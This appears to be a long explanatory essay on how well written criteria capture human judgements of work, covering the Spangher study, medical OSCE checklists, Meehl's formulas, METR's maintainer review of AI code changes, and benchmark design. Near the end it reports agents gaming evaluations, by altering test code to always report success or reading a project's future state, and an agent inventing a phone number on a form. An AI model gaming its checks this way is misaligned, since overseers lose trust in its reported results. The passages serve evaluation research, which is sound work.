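On a Reddit forum for short stories, the programs predict which stories win votes with an AUROC of 0.609. Adding written criteria raises this to 0.665, and the trained model reaches 0.792. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the written criteria therefore capture 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%, of what the trained model can predict. The paper calls the other 43% the articulability gap. Both percentages leave out anything that no predictor caught, including each reader's private taste.

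The programs are a poor test of what careful checking could achieve, because only 17 of their 940 measurements across all tasks establish a definite fact about the work, such as whether code passes its tests. Nearly all the others are surface statistics like length.

### The gaps by field

The paper's main comparisons cover 28 of the 42 tasks, because the others lack a usable trained model or the researchers had not yet scored them. Applying the formula to its scores gives these shares for the written criteria:

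| Field | Tasks | Median share captured | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 92% | 72–100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 91% | 74–95% |
| Journalism | 4 | 88% | 68–95% |
| Law | 2 | 86% | 85–88% |
| Humour | 5 | 85% | 68–96% |
| Creative writing | 5 | 66% | 27–100% |
| Peer review | 3 | 61% | 58–64% |

The paper's introduction groups humour with creative writing and peer review, as fields where people can articulate only 61–85% of the preference, but then calls humour highly articulable. Both descriptions fit the scores, because humour has a median of 85%, close to law and well above peer review, while the other two fields in the group have medians of 61% and 66%. The paper's two lower figures for humour are about the programs, which capture 30% of what the trained model can predict about humour and 34% of what the written criteria can.

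So jokes are fairly easy to describe but hard to check with a program. One of the strongest criteria for a popular joke was that it misdirects the listener before a reveal. For entries to a television show's hashtag game, the written criteria have an AUROC of 0.703 in the main results, but no set of criteria scored above 0.633 when the researchers compared several methods on the same entries. Using the lower figure only reduces the median for humour from 85% to 81%.

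The lowest share in the table, 27%, comes from predicting which posts moderators removed from four Reddit communities about books and stories. Much of the gap between the written criteria and the trained model comes from treating the four communities as one. The criteria had an AUROC of 0.61 when all four communities shared one set of weights, and between 0.70 and 0.84 when Spangher and colleagues fitted the weights separately. The trained model had 0.89 on the four together. The communities had criteria that someone could write down, but they disagreed about which ones mattered. Splitting eight other tasks into subfields did not close their gaps, so this explanation doesn't apply in general.

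Among the coding tasks, code changes have the largest gap, at 28%. That figure is provisional, because the researchers trained the model for this task with a different recipe from the others and plan to replace it.

### Criteria that nobody has found yet

A gap might only mean that the search for criteria stopped too early. To estimate what it missed, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method from ecology. If a third of the animals in a biologist's latest catch belong to species she has never seen before, many species are probably still out there. If none do, she has probably found most of them. The corresponding estimate for criteria is:

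value still to find ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

Here G is how much the search has already improved AUROC, and μ is the proportion of the last round's suggestions that were new. For the short stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the bound is 0.009. That would raise the written criteria from 0.665 to 0.674, still far below 0.792.

The bound assumes that a search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. The researchers tested this by cutting their searches short, calculating the bound at that point, and checking whether the gains in later rounds stayed within it. According to a footnote, the bound held all 30 times, but the full results in the appendix show 18 successes, 2 borderline cases and 10 failures. Most failures came early in a search, and from the third round onwards the bound held 13 times out of 16.

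The researchers also found more direct evidence that the search missed useful criteria. When they added criteria from other teams' search methods, the improvement exceeded the bound on ten of thirteen tasks. With these additions and the bound itself, the average gap on those tasks fell from 38% to 21%, and the gap on the short stories fell from 43% to 27%. The gap disappeared for the BBC's most-read articles and almost disappeared for public comments that led an agency to change a rule. No human expert wrote criteria specifically for the study, and good expert criteria would probably narrow the gaps further.

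Part of the gap could instead come from the language model judge applying the criteria badly. Better instructions for the judge added at most 0.05 to the AUROC, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would change it by at most 0.031.

### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

The trained model might also have done better because it used cues that predict a verdict without reflecting the quality of the work. In an early version of the data on removed posts, the posts that moderators had kept came from only a few days, while the removed ones came from eleven months, so a model could tell them apart partly by the news events they mentioned. The researchers rebuilt the collection so that both groups covered the same period.

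They looked for other such cues in three ways. They scrambled the words of a text to see whether a criterion still predicted the verdict, compared only texts of similar length or age, and asked a language model whether a cue concerned the work or only how someone had collected it. To check these tests, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. The tests correctly flagged the criteria that depended on the mark, including one worded as if it were about comic craft.

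The results after subtracting these cues are much less favourable to the trained model:

| Task | Written criteria | Trained model | Trained model after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for short stories | 0.665 | 0.792 | 0.737 |
| How often other papers cite a paper | 0.724 | 0.884 | 0.773 |
| Acceptance of conference papers | 0.668 | 0.777 | 0.654 |
| Votes for jokes | 0.721 | 0.747 | 0.641 |

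After the cues were subtracted, the trained model still led on only three of thirteen tasks, and one of those leads was within the noise. Spangher and colleagues argue that the other ten results are uninformative because the subtraction also removes real quality. A longer story, for example, may also be a better one. The comparison is also uneven because it removes the cues from the trained model but not from the written criteria. Even so, the headline percentages use scores from before the subtraction, so they probably overstate how much quality the trained model has found that the written criteria miss. The evidence is strongest for short stories and citations.

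### What the unwritten part might be

Spangher and colleagues say they are not claiming that the gap is tacit knowledge of the kind Polanyi and Collins described. They infer the gap from what is left after ruling out other explanations, and nothing in the study shows that a person holds knowledge matching it. They don't separate the knowledge Collins places in bodies from the knowledge he places in societies. They also don't claim that a trained model captures everything a human judge knows.

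The researchers had mixed results when they tried to describe what the written criteria missed. Two people read texts that the trained model rated much higher than the written criteria did. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but found these qualities hard to define further. For citations, giving the written predictor the citation records of similar papers, without adding any criteria, closed 46% of the gap. Apparently much of what it lacked was information about other papers. The same addition closed 12% of the gap for short stories and none of it for jokes.

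The gaps also don't consistently grow or shrink with expertise. They tend to be largest when a crowd votes and smallest when an expert picks a few winners from a pool. This is awkward for defenders of the joint-reading view, who would expect skilled judges to rely most on what they can't spell out. But peer reviewers are skilled, and the gap for their accept-or-reject decisions is among the larger ones, at 39%.

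A trained model predicted the unwritten part of the judgement, whatever it is, so that part can be learned from examples even though it may be hard to list. These gaps therefore don't show that no machine could judge as people do. For the enumerative view, the result is only the same kind of success as FaceNet.

### From judging a text to judging a system

These results are about judgements of individual texts, while the question about AI systems is whether a list can specify what they can do. The results help answer that question only if success at the task consists at least partly in producing work that people would prefer for reasons no one has written down. That is plausible for writing a gripping story, but less so for the scheduling program, where success mostly means that meetings appear at the right time and nothing else breaks.

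Even where the premise holds, written criteria could still rank systems correctly. Suppose a reviewer's opinion of a repair is the sum of a score on the written criteria and an unwritten part. If the unwritten part varies between repairs but has the same average for both systems, its variation will mostly cancel out over five hundred repairs, and reviewers will prefer the system with the better average on the criteria.

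The unwritten part won't cancel out if the systems differ in it, as they may when developers train one of them to satisfy the criteria. System A might average 6 on the criteria and 2 on the unwritten part, for a total of 8. System B, after such training, might average 7 on the criteria and 0.5 on the unwritten part, for a total of 7.5. System B would then score higher on the criteria even though reviewers prefer System A overall.

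Spangher and colleagues found a hint of this in texts written by language models. They took two texts from a pool of candidates, the one ranked highest by the trained model and the one ranked highest by the written criteria. The first ranked around the 70th percentile by the criteria, while the second ranked only around the 60th percentile by the trained model. But they had no human judgements of these texts, and they didn't train any system on the criteria.

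### Checklists and examiners' overall ratings

Medical schools have compared checklists with overall judgements for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move between stations and perform a task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a depressed patient. An examiner can use a checklist with entries like "asked about sleep", marking each as done or not done, or give global ratings, which grade broad qualities such as how well the candidate organised the interview.

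In *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales* (1998), Regehr and colleagues tested both methods in an examination of surgical skills. Experts' global ratings were more consistent from station to station than checklist scores and better at separating residents at different stages of training. The ratings did not improve when examiners also filled in a checklist.

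In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999), Hodges, Regehr and colleagues had 14 medical students, 14 family medicine residents and 14 experienced family doctors each interview two actors for 15 minutes. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores.

One likely reason is that experienced doctors ask fewer questions. The checklist gives a point for each question, but if a patient's first answers make one diagnosis very likely, going through every other possibility wastes time. Whether a missing question is a fault or a sign of skill therefore depends on the interview, as the joint-reading view would predict. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they reached the right diagnosis. Examiners may also have rated the experienced doctors higher because they recognised them by their age or manner.

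The same researchers then looked for what their checklist had missed. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) thought better measures required an understanding of how expert clinicians interview, so they went back to videotapes of 42 of them. A defender of the enumerative view would recommend the same approach.

Later studies have been kinder to checklists. Ilgen and colleagues (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists versus Global Rating Scales in Simulation-Based Assessment*, reviewed 45 studies that used both methods. They pooled the results on a scale where 1 is perfect:

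| What they compared | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Consistency between entries on the same form | 0.66 | 0.92 |

The two kinds of score also had a correlation of 0.76. Global ratings may be highly consistent partly because an examiner who forms a good impression of a candidate gives high marks on every scale, which makes the scales agree without making any of them more accurate.

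Checklists do sometimes recognise experts. In an examination for doctors training in internal medicine, both kinds of score rose equally with experience at 13 of 27 stations, and the global ratings rose without the checklist scores at only one. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* describes a test of 45 doctors performing heart scans. Both methods separated the levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. Its items had five grades, which may explain why it did better than the usual yes-or-no list.

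Global ratings, however, usually have several written headings, so these studies mainly compare many narrow criteria with a few broad ones. The broad criteria leave more to the examiner's judgement. Writing narrow criteria also takes judgement, and *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* points out that doctors often disagree about what to include and how much each item should count. A single set of broad headings may not suit every case, so *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies* tested rating scales written for each case.

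### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have a much larger body of evidence that seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of making a prediction from the same facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, while in mechanical prediction someone puts them into a formula or looks up the answer in a table.

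In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared predictions made by formula with predictions made by experts. In all but one of about twenty studies, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6–16%. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas.

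The formula doesn't even need to be a good one. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), describes how a university committee rated applicants for graduate study in psychology. The committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with how the faculty rated the same students years later. Dawes then put three facts about each applicant on a common scale and added them up:

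score = test result + undergraduate grades + quality of undergraduate college

This had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. Dawes also fitted a formula to the committee's own decisions, so it weighted the three facts roughly as the committee had. Its correlation was 0.25, slightly better than the committee's. Unlike people, a formula applies the same weights every time, and in this case the committee's inconsistency seems to have reduced its accuracy more than any insight improved it. The correlations are low in both cases partly because nobody could follow the applicants the committee had turned down.

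Meehl described one kind of case in which an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he goes almost every week. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula, but anyone can see what it implies. Meehl accepted such exceptions but thought that clinicians believe they have found one far too often, and so overrule the formula when it is right.

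### Choosing, rating and combining cues

An overall judgement involves three jobs. A judge has to choose which cues matter, rate the piece of work on each, and combine those ratings into a verdict. The three bodies of research test different jobs against different standards:

| Comparison | What mainly differs | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and formula | Who combines the cues | What happened later, or a diagnosis made separately |
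| Checklist and global rating | Which cues, and how finely examiners grade them | The candidate's level of training |
| Written criteria and trained model | Whether the cues have names | The verdict people gave |

Formulas are good at combining scores, and Spangher and colleagues add to the evidence for this. They tried several ways of combining their criterion scores, from simple weighted sums to methods that let the meaning of one score depend on another, and the choice made no real difference. This is a problem for the version of the joint-reading view in which the skill lies in weighing known signs together. Zhou and colleagues' ability scales gave that version slightly more support, since combinations improved predictions for one strong model.

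Rating still often needs a person, or a model that has learned from people. A formula can use a score for "no hidden assumptions" only after someone has looked for them. Many formulas that beat clinicians depend on this kind of work, and Grove and Meehl include interviewers' ratings among the facts that a formula might combine. So these studies show that skilled observers should usually supply ratings instead of making the final prediction, but not that we can do without them.

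Most of the articulability gap probably arises in choosing the cues, since neither rating them better nor combining them better closed it. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan thought the trick was to "decide what variables to look at and then to know how to add". Their formulas succeeded because people who knew the subject had already chosen sensible variables. The interview checklist failed to reward experienced doctors because the people who wrote it had chosen thoroughness. The quality of both lists depended on someone's unwritten judgement about what to include.

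The standards in the last column matter just as much. In Dawes's example, the committee could be wrong, and misleading hunches lowered its score. In Spangher and colleagues' study, people's verdicts are correct by definition, so a model gets credit for predicting their prejudices as well as their insights, unless the researchers have marked a prejudice as a spurious cue, as they did with fashionable vocabulary in conference papers. Judges may therefore respond to many things that no list contains and still predict outcomes worse than a short formula, because some of those things are irrelevant.

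An unwritten preference about bug repairs could count as knowledge by one standard and bias by the other. A programmer may dislike a repair because its style is unfamiliar. Her dislike would then help predict whether she accepts the repair, but not whether meetings appear at the right time next January. Or she may dislike it because similar code has caused trouble before, in a way she can't quite recall. Her verdict alone doesn't show which reason applies. Someone would have to track the repairs where her verdict differed from the result of applying the written criteria, and see which of them later failed.

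## Test scores compared with judgements of the finished work

Software maintainers sometimes reject fixes that pass every test. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often this happens when an AI agent writes the fix. An agent is a language model in a harness that lets it carry out a task on its own.

METR took its repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems in twelve open-source projects. The benchmark scores each repair by running tests on it, and METR wanted to know whether the projects' maintainers would accept the repairs that pass.

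### Four maintainers and 296 changes

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects, which account for 95 of the 500 problems. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, four from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions. METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already adopted, and did not tell the maintainers where each change came from.

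The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human changes. A rejection might therefore reflect a strict reviewer rather than a bad change, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Before it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply roughly these averages:

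test score = 57.7%

acceptance rate = 22.8%

adjusted acceptance rate = 22.8% / 0.68 = 33.5%

METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

The 68% is the least certain number here. It is based on only 47 changes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, the adjusted gap would still be about 15 to 29 points. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers are equally strict with sound changes by AIs and by people, but they may have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects.

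METR asked maintainers how close each change was to being acceptable, to check whether they were rejecting changes for trivial reasons. Human changes averaged about 90%. When METR counted every change above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still about half their test scores. Valid changes seldom failed the tests. Maintainers reviewed some of the failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems.

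The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. But one person reviewed all the pytest changes, so the larger gap there might come from the reviewer rather than the project.

### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or didn't follow the project's conventions. In the scheduling program, a change that added an hour to every meeting would fail to solve the problem, while a correct repair that duplicated an existing function would be poor-quality code.

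These reasons show progress that the acceptance rates do not. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes. On many problems where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote a change that worked but whose code was poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

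METR had tried a smaller version of the study in August 2025. In its *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests that the projects' own programmers had written. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't do its main job properly. The staff guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing change. The later study used real maintainers, hid who had written each change and covered many more problems.

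METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. An evaluator would have to try such instructions before concluding that the models lack this capability.

Other limits of the study affect the size of the gap. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. All the changes came from one harness, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, so we can't infer how today's agents would do. The study does show that passing these tests was a poor guide to whether a maintainer would accept a change as it stood.

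### An exam and a set of freelance projects

Recent models also score very differently on exams and on whole pieces of work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made both tests. The exam has difficult questions from many academic fields, with answers that a grader can check against a key. For the index, agents attempt real freelance projects, and people judge whether the finished work is at least as good as a professional's.

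It is tempting to subtract one score from the other and call the remainder the competence that exams miss. A second model shows why this doesn't work. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gives the exam score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic gives its score on the index:

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | about 21% |
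| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |

Subtracting the index score from the exam score gives a gap of 36 points for GPT-6 Astra and 33 for Fable 5.2, which is almost no difference. Dividing the index score by the exam score gives 37% for GPT-6 Astra and 56% for Fable 5.2, which looks like a big improvement. The data give no reason to prefer either calculation, because a percentage of questions and a percentage of projects have different units.

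The difficulty of the exam and that of the index were also set separately. The exam consists of questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, so the first scores were bound to be low. The index uses a professional's work as its standard, but the exam has no such standard, and few people could answer its questions outside their own field.

A project also usually needs several things to go right. Suppose each project had three parts, and a model got each part right 74.2% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete

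0.742 × 0.742 × 0.742 = 0.41

or 41% of the projects, which is almost exactly Fable 5.2's score. The match is a coincidence, but it means that a gap of this size could arise even if the judges cared about nothing that a test of the parts would miss. METR's gap is easier to interpret because the tests and the maintainers assessed the same changes.

The best score on the index has risen quickly. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that this agent was Manus, that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%, and that a panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work. Thirteen months later the best score was at least 41.3%. Developers found ways to make models produce more of what the judges were looking for. It is unclear from the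 scores whether the models learned unwritten standards from examples or whether developers trained them on better checklists.

Human judges sometimes give models high scores. In autumn 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark in which experienced professionals compared work by models and by people without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching people in nearly all sectors. At about the same time, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. GDPval's tasks came with all the necessary context, and models seemed to do less well in occupations where someone has to work out what a client wants. The choice of tasks can therefore matter far more than whether a person or a program does the grading.

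### Whether longer lists would close the gap

METR's tests may have left out criteria that someone could add. Or the maintainers may have responded to so many things, in such varied combinations, that no added criteria would be enough to match their judgements.

Several findings support adding criteria. Most of the maintainers' objections were of familiar kinds, and programs can already check for some of them, such as formatting. In the August 2025 study, METR's staff themselves used a list of five kinds of fault and counted a change as usable only if it had none of them.

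Epoch AI has written rubrics for tasks its own employees do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Epoch later tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them lead its index of benchmark scores (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). So people can write down criteria that reveal shortcomings in models with excellent benchmark results, but a model with full marks on the rubric wouldn't necessarily do the job well.

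People can name a fault without having a usable criterion for it. The last item on METR's list of five was "other code quality issues", which covered almost anything else that might stop a project from using the change. To test for these issues automatically, someone would have to specify what counts as long-winded or brittle code in each project, which METR didn't attempt. In the nearest estimate, which is provisional, Spangher and colleagues estimated that written criteria captured 72% of what a trained model could predict about verdicts on code changes.

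The faults that remain may also become harder to describe as models improve. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* reports one user's impression, from before the launch, that Fable 5.2 still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He found these weaknesses harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors, though he tried.

Most of the gap that METR measured probably comes from criteria that someone could add, since the maintainers could name what was wrong and METR expects instructions to fix much of it. It is harder to tell whether any gap would remain, because the maintainers' own verdicts are noisy. They rejected about 15 of the 47 human changes that their projects had adopted. If all 47 met a list of criteria, the results would differ from the maintainers' verdicts about 15 times, but that wouldn't show that the criteria had missed 15 faults.

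A researcher could turn the maintainers' objections into criteria and apply them to new changes. If the criteria disagreed with a maintainer no more often than a second maintainer did, adding more criteria would help little. METR had two scikit-learn maintainers but divided the changes between them, so its study doesn't measure how often two maintainers disagree.

### Measuring a skill by its results

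Evaluators can sometimes measure what the work achieves instead of relying on criteria or judges. Choosing experiments is a good example, because researchers call this skill "taste" and seldom try to specify it. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* defines research taste as the intuition and judgement that guide a researcher's open-ended decisions when there is no obvious way to find the right answer.

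*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model designs experiments for a given problem and learns from the results, which is one part of this skill. Its eight tasks are in AI research and include training language models and modelling human preferences. The test separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second model, which is the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single powerful chip. The first model then reads the results and plans the next experiment.

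Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same second model and the same budget. The best human attempt at each task became the standard of comparison. Nobody graded the experiments themselves. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much chip time it took to reach a given result:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach score S / hours the model needed to reach score S

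S is the final score of the model or the expert, whichever did worse, and the formula counts that one as having used all 40 hours. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. OpenAI's older model o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the expert matched o1's final score in about 7% of its chip time, or under three hours.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is large mainly because a model's results vary widely from task to task. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

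These results count against the claim that only a skilled judge can assess a skill that nobody can itemise. Jaffe and Sherburn never had to say what makes an experiment good, and a judge who looked only at the methods might have ranked the researchers differently. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A reviewer would probably have preferred the experts' approach, but Fable 5.1's multiplier was 1.68 on the seven tasks it didn't refuse. The interval for that figure is 0.76 to 3.81, so Fable 5.1 may not have been better than the experts.

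By contrast, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured models' taste by how often they preferred the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Across 92 pairs of proposals, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. To get verdicts this consistent, Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only verdicts the researchers felt strongly about. Without carrying out the proposals, we can't tell whether Fable 5 has worse taste than the researchers or disagrees with them in ways that wouldn't affect how the research turned out.

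Even a good outcome measure doesn't specify the skill. The 2.30 figure is an estimate of how much chip time Opus 5.5 would save on similar tasks, and it could change with other tasks, another budget or a different second model. It doesn't describe what Opus 5.5 does differently from an expert, or cover the choice of which problems are worth solving, which Jaffe and Sherburn regard as part of research taste.

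The estimated rate of progress also depends on which outcome is measured. The best models' skill has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025 when measured by chip time. In the same runs, the quality of the final result gives a doubling time of 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

Each task in TasteVal also comes with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that withheld the scoring method from the model. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The lower figures are also unfair to the models, because the experts they were compared with could see their scores.

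For bug repair, useful outcomes would include how long a programmer spends correcting a change before the project can use it, and whether meetings still appear at the right time next January. METR's figure of 26 minutes for the correction time was a guess, though someone could have timed the work. Nobody can check the January meetings until January unless they think to test a winter date.

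## How to evaluate AI systems under each view

A team deciding in July whether to use a model for bug repair can't wait until January to see whether the meetings appear at the right time. On the enumerative view, it should assemble test items that represent the work and check that results on them predict results elsewhere. On the joint-reading view, it should have people who know the work read a great deal of what the model does. The team can often use each approach to detect the other's errors.

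### Designing a test around a claim

Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, describe a way to build a benchmark by working backwards from the claim it has to support. They call it evidence-centred benchmark design, and they adapted it from a framework for educational tests. Designers start with the intended use: which systems they will test, who will rely on the results, and for what. They then make five groups of choices, shown here for a company that may use a model on its own software:

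| Module | What the designers choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The ability they want to measure, and its limits | Repairing faults in scheduling software from a user's complaint |
| Content | The pool of possible items | 2,000 past complaints, each with tests for the repair |
| Adaptation | How they present an item to the model | The harness, the instructions and a two-hour limit |
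| Assembly | Which items from the pool they use | 200 complaints, drawn at random |
| Evidence | How they score each answer and combine the scores | A repair counts if it passes the tests, and the result is the percentage that pass |

Designers have to describe each choice, justify it, and support the justification with evidence. For example, they might justify scoring by tests because programmers rely on the same tests every day. They would then need evidence that programmers approve of the repairs that pass, but METR's maintainers often didn't. Liu and colleagues applied their method to three language benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, and found that the designers had left many of their choices without justification or evidence.

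Random sampling isn't always the best way to cover a domain, since a rare but serious kind of bug may not come up at all. Designers can instead sample each kind separately and weight the results. Suppose half the items come from small projects, where the model repairs 80% of bugs, and half from large ones, where it repairs 20%. Its score is 50%. A customer with 70% of its bugs in small projects should expect a different figure:

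0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark from its generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of items that the benchmark represents. If a model repairs 120 of 200 bugs, its accuracy on those bugs is 60%. The 95% interval for its accuracy on other bugs of the same kind is about 53% to 67%. Evaluators should report this interval whenever they make claims about a capability.

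Evaluators usually adjust the instructions and the harness to get the best out of a model. If they keep whichever settings happen to work best on the test items, the final score will be too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, therefore recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators use separate sets of items. As a rule of thumb, they explore with two to five items, tune on 70–80% of the items, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final result.

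With 200 items, that leaves only 40 to 60 for the final test. A score of 60% on 50 items has a margin of error of nearly 14 points either way, twice the margin for 200 items. The International Network says the number of items in the tuning set matters more than their share of the total, so a team with plenty of items can keep most of them for the final test.

If a list really describes a capability, it should predict results on kinds of work it didn't include. Evaluators can check this by writing down a forecast before they run the model on new projects. If they forecast a success rate of 70% on 50 new bugs, they should expect about 35 repairs, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 3.2. If the model repaired only 24, that would be more than three standard deviations below the forecast, and the list would probably be missing something that matters on the new projects.

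### Scores that rise without the ability

A model may score well because its training data included the test items, a problem known as contamination. Suppose it repairs 60% of the bugs on a public benchmark but only 45% of bugs that users reported after its training ended. Contamination could explain the drop, but the newer bugs may also be harder. Evaluators can check by testing an older model whose training ended before either set existed. If the older model does equally well on both sets, difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop. Evaluators can also keep test items secret, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that does this.

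Saturation is easier to notice. When one model repairs 98 of 100 bugs and another repairs 99, the benchmark no longer measures a meaningful difference between them. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) list five popular benchmarks that had successors within two years. They argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is precise enough for developers to train on. If so, a benchmark can go from good evidence to poor evidence within two years even if its items stay the same.

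Some agents pass by exploiting the test. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which agents looked up a project's future state in its records, or altered the evaluation code so that it always reported success. They also found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks of an airline customer-service benchmark led it to underestimate by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeed on five out of five attempts.

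Evaluators can't detect either problem from a table of scores, so they read transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did during each attempt. CAISI, the NIST centre that tests advanced models, had far too many transcripts for its staff to read. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that the centre had language models search them, using a rubric of known cheating risks for each benchmark. This works well for familiar tricks, but someone has to discover a new trick before anyone can add it to the rubric.

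### Having judges read the work

On the joint-reading view, reading is the main method of evaluation, and the score is at most a reason to look more closely. The closest current practice is what Kapoor and colleagues call open-world evaluation. Evaluators give an agent one long, realistic task, let people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and then study in detail what the agent did.

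In their own example, an agent had to write a simple breathing-exercise app for the iPhone and publish it in Apple's App Store. It wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent therefore met the main criterion, which was publication. It needed avoidable human help only once, when it lost track of some login details.

Closer study showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and that the app's sound switch did nothing. While waiting for approval, the agent had reorganised its own work without prompting, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A pass-or-fail score would have missed all three facts, which a customer would want to know.

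This was a single run, though, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that such evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because the same agent may do much better or worse next time. One success shows that the agent can publish an app under favourable conditions, but not how reliably.

Judges who evaluate hundreds of attempts need a way to choose which transcripts to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests sampling passes, failures, and attempts that barely passed or barely failed. It also recommends checking successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Judges should read some transcripts in full, and can get through more by reading only the start and end of others.

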